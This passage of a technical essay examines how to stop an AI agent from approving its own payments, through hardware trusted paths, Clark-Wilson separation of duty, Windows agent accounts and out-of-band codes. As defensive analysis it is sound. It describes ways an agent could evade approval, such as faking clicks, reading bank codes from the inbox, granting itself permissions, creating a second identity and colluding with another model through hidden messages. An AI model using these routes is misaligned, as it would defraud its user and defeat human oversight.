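The payment triggers only one prompt, which the agent can both see and answer. Microsoft's *User Account Control settings* explains that UAC prompts concern actions that need administrator-level permissions. Sending money through a website doesn't need those permissions, so an agent could empty the bakery's account without triggering a UAC prompt.

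If the agent had the UIAccess privilege, it could answer a UAC prompt on the ordinary desktop, because Microsoft designed the privilege to let assistive programs respond to such prompts. If it had administrator rights, the whole table would be unreliable. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base and notes that they can disable security features. The owner might grant those rights by approving a single request, such as one to install a printer driver through a program that the agent then continues to control.

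If Windows let the bank display its request on the secure desktop, the owner could read the true amount and press a button that the agent couldn't reach. But the bank's server would still receive only a message from the laptop that the owner had approved. To distinguish that message from one the agent had written, the server would need a signature made with a key that the agent can't use. Separate hardware is useful for making such a signature.

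## Can hardware give the person a protected screen and button on the same machine?

If the agent controls the operating system, the bakery owner can't rely on any window or permission on the laptop. But certain chips hold cryptographic keys that the operating system can't read, and many processors can run a small program in isolation from it. Researchers have used this hardware to prove to a server that a person pressed a physical key, and Google built a similar feature into Android.

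These designs depend on attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about the key it holds or the software it runs. On PCs, the evidence usually starts with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. As the computer boots, the TPM records a digest of each important piece of software before that software runs. It can keep a signing key locked unless the digests match those of the approved versions.

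### Evidence that someone touched the keyboard

*Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) deals with spam, fraudulent ad clicks and floods of web requests, which often come from infected computers. Its main component is the attester, a small program that monitors the keyboard and mouse. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that controls memory and devices, isolates the attester from everything else.

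Before an email program sends a message, it gives the attester the message's digest. If someone has just pressed a key or clicked the mouse, typically within the last second, the attester signs the digest together with a nonce, a number that is valid only once. The email program attaches the signature to the message. The receiving server checks that the signature comes from a genuine attester, that the digest matches the message, and that nobody has used the nonce before.

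Signing took less than 10 milliseconds on a 2 GHz processor. The attester had fewer than 500 lines of code, but it needed a hypervisor and a basic operating system, which in a standard set-up came to more than 5 million lines, mostly device drivers. The researchers reduced the total to about 30,000 by keeping only the drivers they needed.

Researchers tested the design on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel. They simulated malware that waited until the person was typing and then used that activity to get its own messages signed. Even so, the design cut the spam that got past a filter by more than 92%, without blocking any legitimate email.

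That is a good result for spam, where the aim is to reduce the volume, but it isn't enough for payments. The attester issues at most one signature per second, so ten minutes of typing could support up to 600 signatures. If the owner spent that time writing to a customer, the agent could get one of those signatures for a $2,000 payment. The signature would name the exact payment and follow a real keypress, but the owner would have pressed the key to write the message.

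Gummadi and colleagues considered a more direct method, in which the attester would briefly take over the screen, keyboard and mouse and ask the person. They acknowledged that this would remove the guesswork, but rejected it because people found the UAC prompts in Windows annoying, and tired users end up clicking OK every time. A prompt for every email or web link would be intolerable, but a bakery pays far fewer invoices, so a prompt for each one may be acceptable.

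### A prompt that suspends the operating system

*Uni-directional trusted path* (Filyanov, McCune and colleagues, 2011) uses the direct method for online transactions. Winandy, a co-author, explains the procedure in *Uni-directional Trusted Path (UTP)* (2011).

For the flour payment, the bank would send the laptop the text "Pay $200 to the flour supplier" and a nonce. Ordinary software, which the agent may control, then starts a confirmation program in the processor's secure mode. Entering this mode suspends the operating system, and the agent with it, while the confirmation program takes over the screen and keyboard. The owner reads the bank's text and presses a key to confirm. The program signs a record of these events with a cryptographic key available only in the secure mode. The operating system then resumes and sends the record to the bank, which checks the signature and the program's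 identity before paying.

The agent can delete the record or refuse to start the program, but then the bank doesn't pay. If the agent requests $2,000 instead, the bank's text shows the owner that amount.

The trusted code is only a few thousand lines, and the design works with existing operating systems and applications. The owner can't use the laptop for anything else while the prompt is open, but that seems a minor inconvenience for an occasional payment.

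Winandy calls the path uni-directional because it proves the person's action to the bank without proving to the person that the prompt is real. An agent could draw an identical prompt on the ordinary desktop. If the person responded to it by pressing a key, the bank would not pay, because the laptop could not produce a valid signature without the secure mode active.

This largely answers the objection that people can't recognize a protected screen. They don't need to recognize it for the payment to be safe, because only a press at the real prompt counts. A fake prompt could still collect a password, as a lookalike UAC prompt could, or make the owner believe a payment had gone through when the bank had received nothing.

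### Reserving a device for one program

Zhou, Gligor and colleagues (2012) wanted a path to protect the secrecy and authenticity of data passing between a device, such as a keyboard, and a program the person trusts. They argued that ordinary computers did not support such a path "with any significant assurance".

Their design uses a small hypervisor beneath the operating system. When a trusted program needs a device, the hypervisor gives that program control of it and keeps the operating system, other applications and other devices from interfering. Other devices are a threat because many can write directly to the computer's memory, so a compromised operating system might use one device to tamper with another. When the program finishes, the operating system can use the device again.

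A bank's program could use such a path to display a payment and read the owner's answer. But the path only connects the program to the device, so the program would still have to sign the approval for the bank.

Drivers, the software that operates hardware devices, are a problem for any design of this kind because the protected program needs one for every device it uses directly. Supporting many models of screen and keyboard takes more code, and every added line could contain a flaw that the agent might exploit. A plain text prompt helps because it needs much less from the graphics hardware than a normal desktop does. Zhou and colleagues also proposed hardware changes to make future trusted paths simpler, which suggests that PCs of the time were not well suited to them.

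### Android Protected Confirmation

A phone manufacturer chooses the phone's screen and buttons, so it knows which drivers a protected prompt needs. Many phones also have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor with its own memory and software. Google used this environment for Android Protected Confirmation, which it introduced with Android 9 in 2018. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) describes the feature as the first in a major mobile system to handle critical transactions completely outside the main operating system.

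Suppose the owner runs the agent on an Android phone that has this feature, so the phone is now the platform. Based on the procedure in Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation*, the flour payment would work like this:

1. The bank's app creates a signing key that works only for messages the person has confirmed in the protected prompt. It sends the bank the public key and a certificate that proves this restriction.
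2. The app sends the payment details to the bank, which returns extra data that includes a nonce.
3. The app requests a prompt with the text "Send $200 to the flour supplier?" The trusted execution environment takes over the screen and displays it.
4. The owner presses the power button twice to confirm, or volume-up to cancel, as 9to5Google described the controls.
5. The protected software that displayed the prompt issues a token showing that the person confirmed this message. With the token, the app can use the key to sign the displayed text and the extra data.
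6. The bank checks the signature, the certificate, the key's restriction and the nonce. It then reads the text to see what the owner approved.

The bank doesn't have to trust the app, but it does have to read the signed text. If the app requested a $2,000 payment but displayed "$200", the signed text would show $200, and the bank could refuse to pay the larger amount. Android Developers warns that the person confirms only the displayed text, so the bank must not assume that the extra data in the message matches it. If the prompt shows the flour supplier's name but the account number appears only in the extra data, the owner hasn't approved the account number.

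Google designed Protected Confirmation to work even if the agent has taken over Android's kernel. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation*, the kernel must not be able to change the screen, fake the person's input or separate the input from the text it answers. Manufacturers can offer the feature only if they can guarantee this.

The guarantee doesn't cover secrecy, and other software on the phone may be able to learn the prompt's contents. Android Developers therefore advises against displaying anything in the prompt that is too sensitive to show on the phone normally. This is a minor drawback when the person is approving an invoice.

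### Why Google deprecated it

TechTarget's *Android P security improves authentication trust and data privacy* reported in 2018 that the feature would be optional because it depended on hardware. Google demonstrated early uses, including money transfers with the Royal Bank of Canada. Adoption remained low, and Google later deprecated the feature, meaning developers should no longer build on it.

Johnson's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a proposed change to Android's code, gives high maintenance costs for manufacturers and low adoption by app developers as the reasons for the deprecation. Manufacturers needed a substantial amount of device-specific code in the trusted execution environment to draw the confirmation prompt.

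Android's sample code left device makers to build the hardest part, a secure display and secure input. The sample provides neither, according to notes in a copy published by the phone company Unplugged, and its input component is named "NotSoSecureInput".

Few phones had the feature, so app developers had little reason to support it, and because few apps used it, manufacturers had little reason to maintain it. Neither of Johnson's reasons is a security flaw. The deprecation is therefore good evidence that the feature cost too much for the demand at the time, but we can't infer much from it about how well the feature protected people. AI agents that operate phones may increase the demand, but the cost would probably remain a problem unless manufacturers could share more of the code or banks were willing to pay.

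A notice in the e Foundation's published copy of Android's code suggests authentication-bound keys as a partial replacement for the protected prompt. The phone lets an app use such a key only after the person authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint. Johnson concedes that these keys are less secure than the prompt, though more widely available. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that the secure hardware can verify that the fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen. The owner therefore relies on the app and Android to show the real payment.

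### What each signature proves

Suppose the bank receives a valid signature for the $200 payment. What it can conclude depends on the design:

| Design | What the signature shows | What must be sound besides the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Not-a-Bot | Someone used the keyboard or mouse shortly before the signature | About 30,000 lines of code, including the hypervisor |
| Uni-directional trusted path | Someone pressed a key in answer to the bank's text about this payment | A few thousand lines of code |
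| Android Protected Confirmation | Someone confirmed the exact text that was on the screen | The phone's trusted execution environment |
| Android key that needs a fingerprint for each use | Someone with an enrolled finger touched the sensor | The secure key storage for the fingerprint check, plus the app and Android for the text |

Breckenridge and colleagues explain the differences by two components, trusted input and trusted display. A trusted input is a button, sensor or keypad that the agent cannot operate through software. A trusted display is a screen, or part of one, on which the agent cannot show a false request. A button sends only a yes, so its meaning depends on the question on the screen. With a trusted keypad, the owner can enter the amount and account number, so the message specifies the payment even if the display is unreliable.

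Most of these signatures don't identify the owner. An employee who found the laptop open could also confirm the flour payment. Winandy mentions that the confirmation program can also authenticate the user, and a phone can do this by requiring a fingerprint. Without such a step, the bank can tell that a person approved the payment but not who it was.

### Relying on the manufacturer

The bank can't inspect the owner's device, so it has to trust the manufacturer's certificate. If the manufacturer issued certificates carelessly, or its protected software had a serious flaw, an agent might be able to produce approvals that looked genuine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, discusses TrustZone, the technology behind the trusted execution environment in many phones. TrustZone software differs between vendors, and the survey cites a review of security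 vulnerabilities in such systems.

Attestation has limits even when the hardware is sound. Breckenridge and colleagues note that attestation describes a device only at the moment of the check. On phones, the evidence depends on Google or Apple, whose servers must be reachable to issue it.

These are real weaknesses, but the owner already depends on the manufacturer whenever they use the device. A protected prompt adds some code that has to be sound, but the bank no longer has to trust the browser, the operating system or the agent. That seems worthwhile for payments. The greater practical risk may be that the manufacturer drops the feature, as Google did, and leaves the bank with a weaker replacement.

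### New prompts for AI agents

Several designs from 2026 return to the idea of a trusted prompt, but mostly build it in software. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a card in the browser's own frame, outside the web page. The browser fills in the card from the action's actual details, such as the recipient and amount, instead of the model's description. The page can't alter the card, and the action doesn't run by default. This would stop a malicious invoice page from disguising a payment, but an agent that controlled the browser or the operating system could still do so.

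*ANX* (2026), a protocol for agents' interactions with software, includes a confirmation dialog for people only, which obtains a token that the language model never receives. This protection assumes that ANX's core software is intact and that users can tell the dialog from an imitation. The hardware designs don't need either assumption to reject a false button press.

There is less evidence that hardware can protect a complete agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* found that TrustZone research mostly focused on protecting the data a model uses while it runs, and had not demonstrated full agents that use tools. This gap matters less for approvals, because only the approval prompt and the signing key need protection, and the agent can run outside the protected area.

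Breckenridge and colleagues urge makers of mobile operating systems to provide a confirmation prompt that the trusted execution environment draws, either by reviving Google's feature or by building an equivalent for iPhones. Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues in 2026 give some evidence that this could be enough, because a second device added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation on the same machine. That result applies only if the machine's confirmation is trustworthy, and a bank can't assume its customers' laptops have such a prompt.

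## Do the person and the agent count as two separate parties?

Separation of duty is a rule that no party may complete a sensitive transaction alone. In a large company, for example, one employee might order goods and another approve the payment, so stealing through a false order would take both. A similar split, in which the agent proposes the flour payment and the owner approves it, has no effect unless the bank can tell the agent and the owner apart. Even then, an owner who knows only what the agent reports is a weaker check than a second employee with separate information.

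### Integrity in business records

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the rule to computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military standards such as the Orange Book dealt mainly with secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, which means keeping fraud and error out of their records. The bakery loses little if an employee reads the flour invoice, but it could lose money if the employee changes the account number on it.

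This aim calls for different controls. A military system labels a document, say as secret, and checks whether a person may read or write documents with that label. In Clark and Wilson's model, each record has a set of programs that may change it, and each user has permission to run particular programs on particular records. A bank employee can't type a new balance into an account, but might be allowed to run the program that makes a transfer.

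Clark and Wilson took two practices from bookkeeping. One is the well-formed transaction, a change that keeps the records consistent with each other. Bookkeepers traditionally wrote in ink, corrected mistakes with new entries, and matched each payment with an entry elsewhere in the books. The other practice is separation of duty, which helps keep the records consistent with the world.

*Commercial Security*, a page from the University of Cambridge's computer science department, explains that the data in a business system are a model of part of the business. People can count the stock or money and compare it with the records, but a computer usually can't. Clark and Wilson therefore divided a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. If a different person carries out each step, the records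 should match reality unless some of those people conspire. Someone who controlled every step could keep the books balanced while paying an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

In October 1987, computing societies and two US government bodies sponsored a three-day workshop in response to the paper, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

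### The nine rules

The model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items are the records whose integrity the system protects, such as the bakery's balance, its pending payments and the bank's log. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever people type and any invoice that arrives by email.

It also has two kinds of program. A transformation procedure changes constrained data from one valid state to another, and an integrity verification procedure checks that the data are valid. For example, if the bakery starts the day with $5,000 and the log shows one payment of $200, a verification procedure would check that the balance is now $4,800.

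Five certification rules (C1 to C5) describe what people must establish about the programs and permissions, and four enforcement rules (E1 to E4) describe what the computer must do automatically. Clark and Wilson wanted to rely on enforcement as much as possible, because certification is difficult and people have to repeat it whenever a program changes.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly establish whether the constrained data are valid. |
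| C2 | Every transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data. A security officer lists the data that each one may change. |
| C3 | The permissions in E2 must keep duties separate. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to a log for someone to reconstruct what happened. Programs can add to the log but not erase it. |
| C5 | A transformation procedure that receives unconstrained data must either turn them into valid constrained data or reject them, whatever they contain. |
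| E1 | Only transformation procedures may change constrained data, and only the data listed for them under C2. |
| E2 | The system must keep a list of which user may run which program on which data, and allow nothing else. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | Only someone authorized to certify a program may change the lists attached to it, and that person may not run the program. |

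Each entry in the E2 list is a triple of user, program and data. Permissions that linked users directly to data would be too coarse for the flour payment, because the agent and the owner both need to change the same pending payment but should do so through different programs.

### The $200 payment under the rules

Suppose the bank gives the agent its own identity and lists two triples:

- the agent may run "propose payment" on the pending payments
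- the owner may run "approve payment" on the pending payments and the bakery's balance

The emailed invoice and the proposal that the agent writes after reading it are both unconstrained data. Under C5, "propose payment" must check the proposal before adding it to the pending payments, for example by confirming that the account number has a valid format and that the bakery can afford the amount. It must handle any input safely, including deliberately deceptive text.

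C5 is also a good reason not to use the AI model as a transformation procedure. Nobody can certify that a language model will produce valid output for every possible invoice. The model can instead supply input to the bank's program, which is much simpler to check.

A thief's account number also has a valid format, so the bank's program can't establish that the payment is right, and someone has to approve it. Under E3, the bank authenticates the owner separately from the agent, and under E2 it confirms that the owner may run "approve payment". Under C3, someone must already have checked that the agent's identity doesn't also have this permission. The bank then sends the money, changes the balance to $4,800 and adds the payment to the log.

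If the owner had approved a $200 payment to a thief, the balance would also be $4,800. The verification procedure would find nothing wrong because the records would match each other, even though the bakery didn't owe the money.

E4 prevents the agent from adding "approve payment" to its own permissions. It also has to cover indirect routes, because an agent that can open the bank's settings page as the owner, or reset the owner's password by email, can give itself the permission.

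Taken literally, E4 also forbids the owner from both approving payments and managing the permission to approve them. A one-person bakery would need someone at the bank to manage that permission. A bank might reasonably relax that part for a small business, as long as the agent still couldn't change the list.

### Static and dynamic separation of duty

Static separation of duty fixes the roles in advance, so an identity that may propose payments may never approve one. With dynamic separation, the same identity may do both jobs, but not for the same payment. A dynamic rule suits an office with two bookkeepers, because each can approve the other's payments and cover for the other during holidays. The system must record who proposed each payment, because the permission list alone doesn't determine who may approve it.

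The bakery doesn't need the full version of either. The owner may spend the bakery's money without anyone else's agreement, so there is no reason to stop them from both proposing and approving a payment. A static limit that lets the agent propose payments but never approve them is enough.

A dynamic rule could be dangerous if the agent had permission to approve payments. An agent that could create a second agent identity might propose a payment under one identity and approve it under the other. This would satisfy the rule because the bank would see two different names.

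### One account, one party

Suppose the agent works in the owner's session and uses the owner's bank login. The bank authenticates only one user, the owner. When a request to approve the payment arrives, the bank checks whether the owner is allowed to approve it, and the result is the same whether the owner or the agent sent the request.

A rule based on identity can't admit the owner and exclude the agent when both have the same identity. If the bank lets their shared user account approve payments, the agent can approve its own proposals, and if it doesn't, the owner can't approve anything either. A stricter rule, dynamic separation, stops users from approving payments they proposed themselves, but it doesn't help. The bank would refuse every payment the agent proposed, because the proposer and the approver would always be the same user.

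The log has the same problem. It might show that the owner both proposed and approved a payment at 10:02. The timing looks suspicious, but a person working quickly could leave the same record.

Tagging the agent's processes, as Windows can, would improve the log on the laptop. It wouldn't stop the payment unless the bank received the tag, trusted the laptop to report it accurately and checked it before paying. As of late November 2026, Microsoft also planned to use Entra, its identity service for organizations, to distinguish agents' actions from people's.

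Companies face the same choice when they give agents access to their internal systems. Microsoft (2026), whose Agent 365 service manages agents, distinguishes agents with delegated access, which work on behalf of users, from agents with their own access. Delegation is convenient because the agent can use whatever the user can, but this also lets the agent give the user's approval unless the service checks for the agent as well as the user. In May 2026, Agent 365's support was generally available for agents with delegated access and for background agents with their own access, but still in preview for agents that join a team's workflow under their own access.

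### Accounts, sessions and virtual machines

If the agent has a separate account, the computer can apply E2 and E3 to it and record its actions separately. But the separate account doesn't fully determine what the agent can click, because Windows can run a program under one account on another user's desktop.

A separate session closes that gap because the agent's clicks land on its own screen and can't press a button on the owner's. Microsoft says this reduces the risk of interface spoofing and input injection, in which software imitates a genuine window or sends it false input. Among the common ways to run an agent on the owner's laptop, a separate session is the minimum separation that would keep the agent away from an ordinary approval dialog.

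The two sessions still share one copy of Windows, so the separation could fail if the agent obtained administrator rights or exploited a serious flaw in the kernel. A virtual machine reduces this risk by giving the agent a simulated computer with its own operating system, which a hypervisor keeps apart from the owner's. The agent can be an administrator inside the virtual machine without becoming one on the laptop.

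Running a full virtual machine for every small task takes a lot of memory. As of June 2026, Microsoft was still planning lighter "micro-VMs" for higher-risk work, citing research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

An organization can also put the agent on a different machine. Windows 365 for Agents, which runs each agent on a Cloud PC in a data centre, became generally available in June, according to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026). If an attacker takes over the agent, the organization can discard that Cloud PC. Using a separate machine strongly protects the owner's laptop, but no cloud machine gives the same protection to a bank account that the owner signs in to on it.

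Some kinds of containment don't separate the agent from the person in this way. Microsoft's Execution Containers also offer process isolation, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can use while it runs within the user's environment. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, uses it to limit what generated code can do. Process isolation could stop the bakery's agent from contacting the bank at all, but if the agent can contact the bank, process isolation doesn't make it a separate party from the person.

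### Windows agent workspace

Microsoft built agent workspace for agents that click and type in ordinary programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced it for Copilot Actions, an agent that can update documents, book tickets and send emails. The agent runs under its own standard account, which has no administrator rights. It has its own desktop in a separate Windows session, where it can work while the person uses the computer.

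The announcement's four principles are that agents should have accounts separate from people's, start with limited permissions that the person can revoke, carry a signature from a trusted source, and process data only for clearly defined purposes. The signature lets Microsoft block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly behaved.

Microsoft's help page adds more demanding goals, several of which closely resemble Clark and Wilson's rules. Agents' actions should be distinguishable from the user's, and Windows should be able to verify them with a tamper-evident log, a requirement similar to C4. An agent's permissions should be specific and time-limited, and should never exceed those of the person who started it. Users should approve both the agent's actions and any requests for their data. The preview didn't yet meet all of these goals, and Microsoft was still introducing stricter rules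 for agent accounts in stages.

File access shows how the permissions work in practice. The agent can request six folders in the person's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In preview versions from December 2025, Windows asks for consent by default, and the person can set each agent to one of three options:

- "Allow always" lets the agent open the six folders whenever it needs them.
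- "Ask every time" makes Windows ask before the agent gets access.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

The owner therefore makes one choice for all six folders. An owner who wants the agent to read one invoice in Downloads may also be allowing it to read and change everything in Documents.

Windows controls access to the folders covered by the prompt, so the agent can't open them merely by ignoring its instructions. Approval for a sensitive action, such as sending money, depends on the agent's own software, which has to recognize that a click is important and ask. Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for such actions.

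The separation makes the answer to such a question more meaningful, because if the question appears on the owner's desktop, the agent can't answer it with a synthetic click from its own session. But the software that displays the question must still wait for the answer, and the agent must not have another way to make the payment.

Microsoft also lets people watch the agent and take over, which is useful when the agent gets stuck. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), everything that happens in the workspace counts as the agent's activity. If the owner takes over and presses Confirm there, Windows will presumably log the click as the agent's. It is therefore better for the owner to give their own approvals outside the workspace.

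The workspace has one clear advantage over UAC prompts. Microsoft says it built the workspace on recognized security boundaries and will defend it under its servicing criteria, but it makes no such commitment for UAC.

Only an administrator can turn the feature on, which fits the spirit of E4. It is then on for everyone who uses the computer. Organizations can also manage the feature centrally and examine the agent accounts' activity in the usual event logs.

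### Its status in late 2026

Agent workspace was in private preview in November 2025. The help page, last updated that December, describes it as experimental and off by default. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a general release since, so a business shouldn't assume that its laptops have it.

Microsoft's more recent announcements focus on Execution Containers, which the company presented at its Ignite conference in November 2026 as a way for organizations to govern their agents (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*). This design directly applies E4, because the agent doesn't control the containers' policies and so can't grant itself more access.

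The containers are now generally available, but some kinds are more mature than others. The non-interactive sessions that Microsoft planned to release first are probably of little use to an agent that has to click through a bank's website. Process containers provide the weaker kind of separation. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that tools for managing them through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were due "soon".

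To make the person and the agent two separate parties today, a small business could manually create a second user account on Windows, macOS or Linux and run the agent there. This takes some effort, and not every agent supports it. A larger organization could use Cloud PCs, which Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) promotes for both people and agents.

### What the two accounts may still share

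An agent with its own account and desktop may still be able to read or change things the owner relies on, such as the files in the six folders. Suppose the owner keeps a spreadsheet of suppliers' account numbers in Documents and checks each payment against it. If the agent can edit the spreadsheet, the same wrong number might appear both there and in the proposed payment, and the owner would find that they matched.

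By default, agent accounts can also use programs installed for all users and open folders available to every account, such as the public folders. Microsoft suggests limiting access to programs by installing them only for particular users or agents. The shared folders are easy to overlook because the owner never sees a prompt for them.

An agent may not need files or on-screen windows, because Windows has agent connectors that let it use an application's data and functions directly. Windows asks for permission before an agent runs a connector, and by default keeps connectors inside the workspace. But if a connector gave the agent access to the owner's email, or if the agent's account were signed in to the same inbox, the agent could again read the bank's one-time codes.

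The owner's browser normally keeps its cookies and saved sign-ins in a part of the user profile outside the six folders, so a browser that the agent opens won't already be signed in to the bank. This protection is lost if the owner signs in to the bank for the agent, and may be lost if the owner turns on browser synchronization in the agent's account, which can copy saved passwords to it.

If the agent signs in with the owner's bank login, the two share one identity at the bank, where separation matters most, even though they have separate Windows accounts. The bank has to provide a separate identity for the agent that can propose payments but not approve them. Many business accounts already offer this for employees, so the bakery's owner could add the agent as if it were a junior bookkeeper. Ordinary personal accounts usually don't have this option.

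Even then, the owner must give the approval through something the agent can't operate. Approving payments in a browser on the owner's desktop can work if the agent is confined to its own session. But if a second agent runs in the owner's session, it can press the approval button even though the first agent can't.

### An assistant differs from a second employee

Clark and Wilson had employees in mind. Two employees have different jobs, know different things and answer to the same employer. An employee who approves a false invoice for a colleague risks dismissal or prosecution and may gain nothing from it.

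The agent is supposed to act for the owner, who bears the loss if the money goes to the wrong place. In one way this makes the owner a better approver than an employee, because nobody has a stronger interest in catching a mistake. The owner also has no reason to conspire with the agent to steal from their own bakery.

But the owner bought the agent to save work, and may depend on it for nearly everything they know about the payment. In Clark and Wilson's four steps, the person who authorizes a payment can rely on separate reports from the people who recorded the goods and the invoice. The bakery's agent might read the order, the delivery note and the invoice, fill in the payment and write the request for approval. If it made a mistake early on, the payment and the request would agree with each other because both would repeat the mistake.

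The owner can restore some independence by checking one fact that didn't come through the agent. For instance, the owner knows whether the flour arrived, and could compare the account number with an old paper invoice. This takes about a minute and is much better evidence than rereading the agent's explanation. The check may not be worthwhile for a regular $200 payment to a known supplier, but it probably is for a new supplier or a changed account number.

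An owner can also deliberately let the agent approve actions, for example by giving it the password to the approving account, and separate accounts can't prevent that.

### A second AI model as the approver

A developer might have a second model review each payment to avoid interrupting the owner. The second model could have its own account and credentials, and the bank could require both models to agree. This would satisfy the literal wording of E3 and C3. The second model can also catch mistakes, such as an amount that differs from the invoice.

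How much a second model's review helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 20 out of 1,000 payments wrong, and the second misses one in ten of those errors. Only two wrong payments get through. But if half of the 20 errors come from misleading invoices that fool both models, all ten of those get through. The second model still catches nine of the other ten, so 11 of the 20 wrong payments get through instead of two.

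An AI reviewer will probably make some of the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Two copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. If the agent and the reviewer read the same invoice, both also read any instructions an attacker planted in it. Using a different model for the review should help somewhat, but giving the reviewer its own name and account doesn't make its errors independent of the agent's.

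Restricting the reviewer's input may help more. If it received only the pending payment and a protected list of suppliers, and not the invoice or the first model's reasoning, text in the invoice would be much less likely to influence it. But for a check this narrow, an ordinary program that compares account numbers would be more predictable than a model.

The second model also needs protection from the first, which may be able to change the second's instructions or write its answer if both run under the same account. Even if the second model does well in tests as a reviewer, its approval isn't the owner's. It can reduce the number of bad proposals that reach the owner, or replace the owner's approval for small payments if the owner has agreed to that in advance. The bank should record such payments as approved by software.

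### When the two parties cooperate

Clark and Wilson accepted that separation of duty fails if the parties collude. They suggested choosing the people for some tasks at random, so that a dishonest employee can't be sure of working with an accomplice. An employee who wants help with a fraud also has to ask somebody, who might report it.

This reasoning is weaker for AI models. Two misaligned models could exchange messages through the proposal or a shared folder, and a message might look like an ordinary payment reference. Copies of the same model may not need to communicate, because they could respond to the same situation in the same way. Choosing the reviewer at random therefore helps little if every candidate is a copy of the same model.

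A person and an agent can also cooperate against someone else. Suppose the bakery hires a bookkeeper and asks the bank to require two parties for any payment above $1,000. The bookkeeper has an agent with its own account. If the agent proposes a $2,000 payment and the bookkeeper approves it, the bank sees two identities, but the bookkeeper may have told the agent what to propose.

Microsoft's principle that an agent's permissions shouldn't exceed its user's doesn't solve this. Under a dynamic rule, the bookkeeper may already have permission both to propose and to approve, so the agent can propose the payment without exceeding the bookkeeper's permissions. The bank has to count the bookkeeper and the agent as one party to protect the owner from the bookkeeper, but as two to protect the bookkeeper from a faulty agent. It can do both only if it records which person each agent works for.

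## When does a second device or channel stop the agent from approving its own actions?

The bakery owner could approve the flour payment on a phone instead of the laptop. This is out-of-band confirmation, in which a person approves a request over a separate channel from the one that carried it. As with the emailed bank code, it gives no protection if the agent can use the second channel too. Other channels are safe from the agent but don't show the owner the payment being approved.

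### What counts as out-of-band

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe an out-of-band device as a physical device that the person possesses and controls. It must communicate securely with the service over a channel independent of the one the person is using to sign in. A phone with the bank's app can qualify.

A short-lived secret links the two channels. The bank can send a code to the phone for the owner to type into the laptop, or display a code on the laptop for the owner to enter on the phone. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes, and the service must limit failed attempts when codes are this short. NIST used to allow an easier method, in which the person compared codes on two screens and tapped to approve. NIST's *Change Log* says the current edition disallows it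 because people may tap without comparing the codes.

NIST forbids email for out-of-band authentication because a password may be enough to open the inbox, someone may intercept the message on its way, and an attacker may reroute it. The first reason is close to the risk from AI agents, which NIST does not mention here. An agent in the owner's session may not even need the password, because the owner has usually left the inbox open.

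The ban doesn't cover codes used to validate an email address or recover an account, so a bank could follow NIST's rule for sign-ins while letting anyone who can read the owner's inbox start an account recovery.

NIST accepts a second channel that ends on the same device as the first, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the person's participation. An emailed code therefore isn't out-of-band if the agent can read the inbox, because the agent can copy the code from one channel to the other while the owner does nothing. Neither is a texted code if the owner's phone copies messages to the laptop. Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on what the agent can access, which can change when the owner connects a new account.

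Circle, which provides cryptocurrency wallets for agents, now warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives their codes. Breckenridge and colleagues call this warning sensible but object that it leaves the user responsible for keeping the agent away from the codes. A user who asks an agent to summarize the morning's email is unlikely to think about bank codes.

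NIST's rules also concern signing in, not approving a payment. If a code reaches only the owner's phone, its correct entry shows that someone with the phone passed it on. The owner can't know what the code will authorize unless the message also describes the payment.

### The parties and their channels

Breckenridge and colleagues define a goal that covers both problems. They call it an "inalienable" human in the loop because the agent can't remove the person's approval from the process. They add a trusted entity alongside the person, the platform and the service. This entity is usually a device outside the agent's control, but it could also be a place, such as a bank branch.

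Messages between these parties travel over four types of channel. The types differ in whether the agent can read messages and whether it can insert messages of its own:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent insert false messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

Each channel runs in one direction, so a device's screen and its button can be channels of different types. The agent can block or delay messages on every channel, so no design in this model can guarantee that the flour supplier gets paid. A design can only guarantee that the bank won't pay without the owner's approval.

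An approval method starts with enrollment, when the bank obtains a verification key. The bank then uses that key to check the proof it receives for each approval. In the model, the person reads a request, decides yes or no, and sends the reply the method prescribes. The decision is an input to the model, because no protocol can determine whether the person wants to buy flour.

A method must have two properties. Completeness means that if everyone follows the method and the agent doesn't interfere, the bank accepts an honest person's approval. Approval-binding means that, whatever the agent does, the bank accepts a proof for a message only if the person received a request for that message and approved it. In symbols:

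If Verify(k, m, p) = 1, then Approved(m) = 1.

Here k is the verification key, m is a message such as "Pay $200 to the flour supplier", and p is the proof. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A bank could satisfy approval-binding by rejecting every payment, or completeness by accepting every payment.

The definition assumes that the bank is honest and carries out exactly the message it verified. It also does not cover replay, the reuse of an old approval, which a service can prevent by including a nonce (a value used only once) in the message.

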